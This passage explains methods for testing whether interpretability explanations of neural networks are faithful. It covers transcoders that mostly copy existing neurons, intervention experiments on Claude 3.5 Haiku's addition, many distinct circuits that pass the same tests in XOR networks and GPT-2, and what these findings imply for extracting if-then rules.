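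Almost all of the agreement comes from features that copy neurons the model already had. Low similarity alone doesn't prove that a transcoder is wrong, given Olah's point about side effects, but the other features should still add something to the match if they capture real combinations of neurons, and together they add almost nothing. Many of them also depend on the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in those weights. Only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those copied neurons.

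A simpler replacement keeps a layer's most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. In later layers of Gemma 3 4B, its Jacobian matched the original layer's at least as well as the transcoder's did. After a small trained correction, its next-word predictions were also closer than the transcoder's to the original model's, even though it reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

Transcoders did better at isolating some specific concepts. They had features for about three quarters of the two-word phrases tested, while single neurons represented almost none of them. Such a feature may help detect a phrase even if the layer doesn't use that feature in its computation.

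In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers tended to resemble the model's neurons least. This is consistent with the shortcut in the Boolean model, but a feature can differ from every individual neuron and still be faithful.

### Changing a feature inside the model

In an intervention, researchers change an internal feature while the original model runs and check whether the rest of the model responds as the proposed mechanism predicts. Ameisen and colleagues needed such tests because their explanations match the model's output by construction. For each prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as fixed numbers and hold the attention patterns constant, which reproduces the original output exactly, however good or bad the features are.

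In one of their explanations, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59 using one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. The researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, which disrupted the last-digit path, left the size estimate mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The correct answer alone could not have supported this explanation, because every correct way of adding gives 95.

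A confirmed prediction can be weak evidence for an explanation. Suppose that, according to an explanation, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. With attention held constant, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the link between them comes from the same weights that the intervention uses. Testing whether C and the word's probability also change is more informative.

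Ameisen and colleagues also switched off every feature in the explanations for 20 prompts, one at a time. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the original model and in its replacement. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they differed considerably more after further layers. The explanations are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

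The case studies are weaker tests than these averages. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often set them to the negative of their normal values, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm the general direction of an effect but provide less evidence about its exact size.

Setting neurons to zero can also have a large effect without showing that they hold the fact in question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values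 for every question, so the model needed them to be on, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More than one proposed mechanism can pass every intervention test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, which was small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

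They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether certain units hold an intermediate value, the researchers copied the units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the units do hold that value, the output should change as it would in the algorithm. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of assigning steps to units that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

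Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of assignments that passed rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found many circuits for one task in GPT-2. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. One circuit had 1,158 connections and another had 1,289. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Each circuit got every test case right when the researchers set all other connections to zero.

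Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little overlap, but ordinary searches from different random starting points also found different circuits. Twenty such searches produced accurate circuits that together used 6,560 connections, only 20 of which appeared in every circuit.

These tests show that each circuit is enough for the task on its own, but not how much each one contributes when the whole model runs. A model with parallel routes could use both. Another result suggests that some connections matter much more than others. Three connections alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues stress that no single connection is indispensable, but the model clearly depends on the three as a group.

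Different circuit diagrams may also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They used rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

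Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so a difference between two diagrams isn't enough to show that the model works in two ways. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules. They leave open whether circuits made of transcoder features vary in the same way.

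Yavuz similarly found that two separate sets of neurons within one group can each be said to cause a model's answer. The model answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of a group of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

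### What carries over to if-then rules

Rules fitted to a network's outputs only have to match its final outputs, while transcoders have to match it at every layer. The cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean model met this stricter requirement and still left out one of the model's steps, so matching final outputs is even weaker evidence about the steps a network takes.

Like a limit on tree size, the sparsity penalty favours short explanations. It favours one datapoint feature over three separate ones, just as a size limit can favour B over A in the loan example. When decompositional rule extraction rewrites conditions on hidden units as conditions on the inputs, it can lose a step, as the cross-layer transcoder does.

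A transcoder's features correspond to patterns of activation inside the model, so a researcher can test one by changing it and checking what follows. The surrogate rule "approve if B" can't be tested this way because it has no corresponding internal part to change. Changing B in an application can show that the network ignores it, but no change to the inputs can distinguish the one-unit loan network from the two-unit one.

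To test whether a rule describes how the network works, researchers must first propose which hidden units compute each of its conditions. They can then change those units and compare the network's response with the rule's prediction. If the prediction fails, the proposed assignment is wrong, though the same rule might still fit different units. If it succeeds, the XOR network gives them reason to test other assignments before accepting this one.
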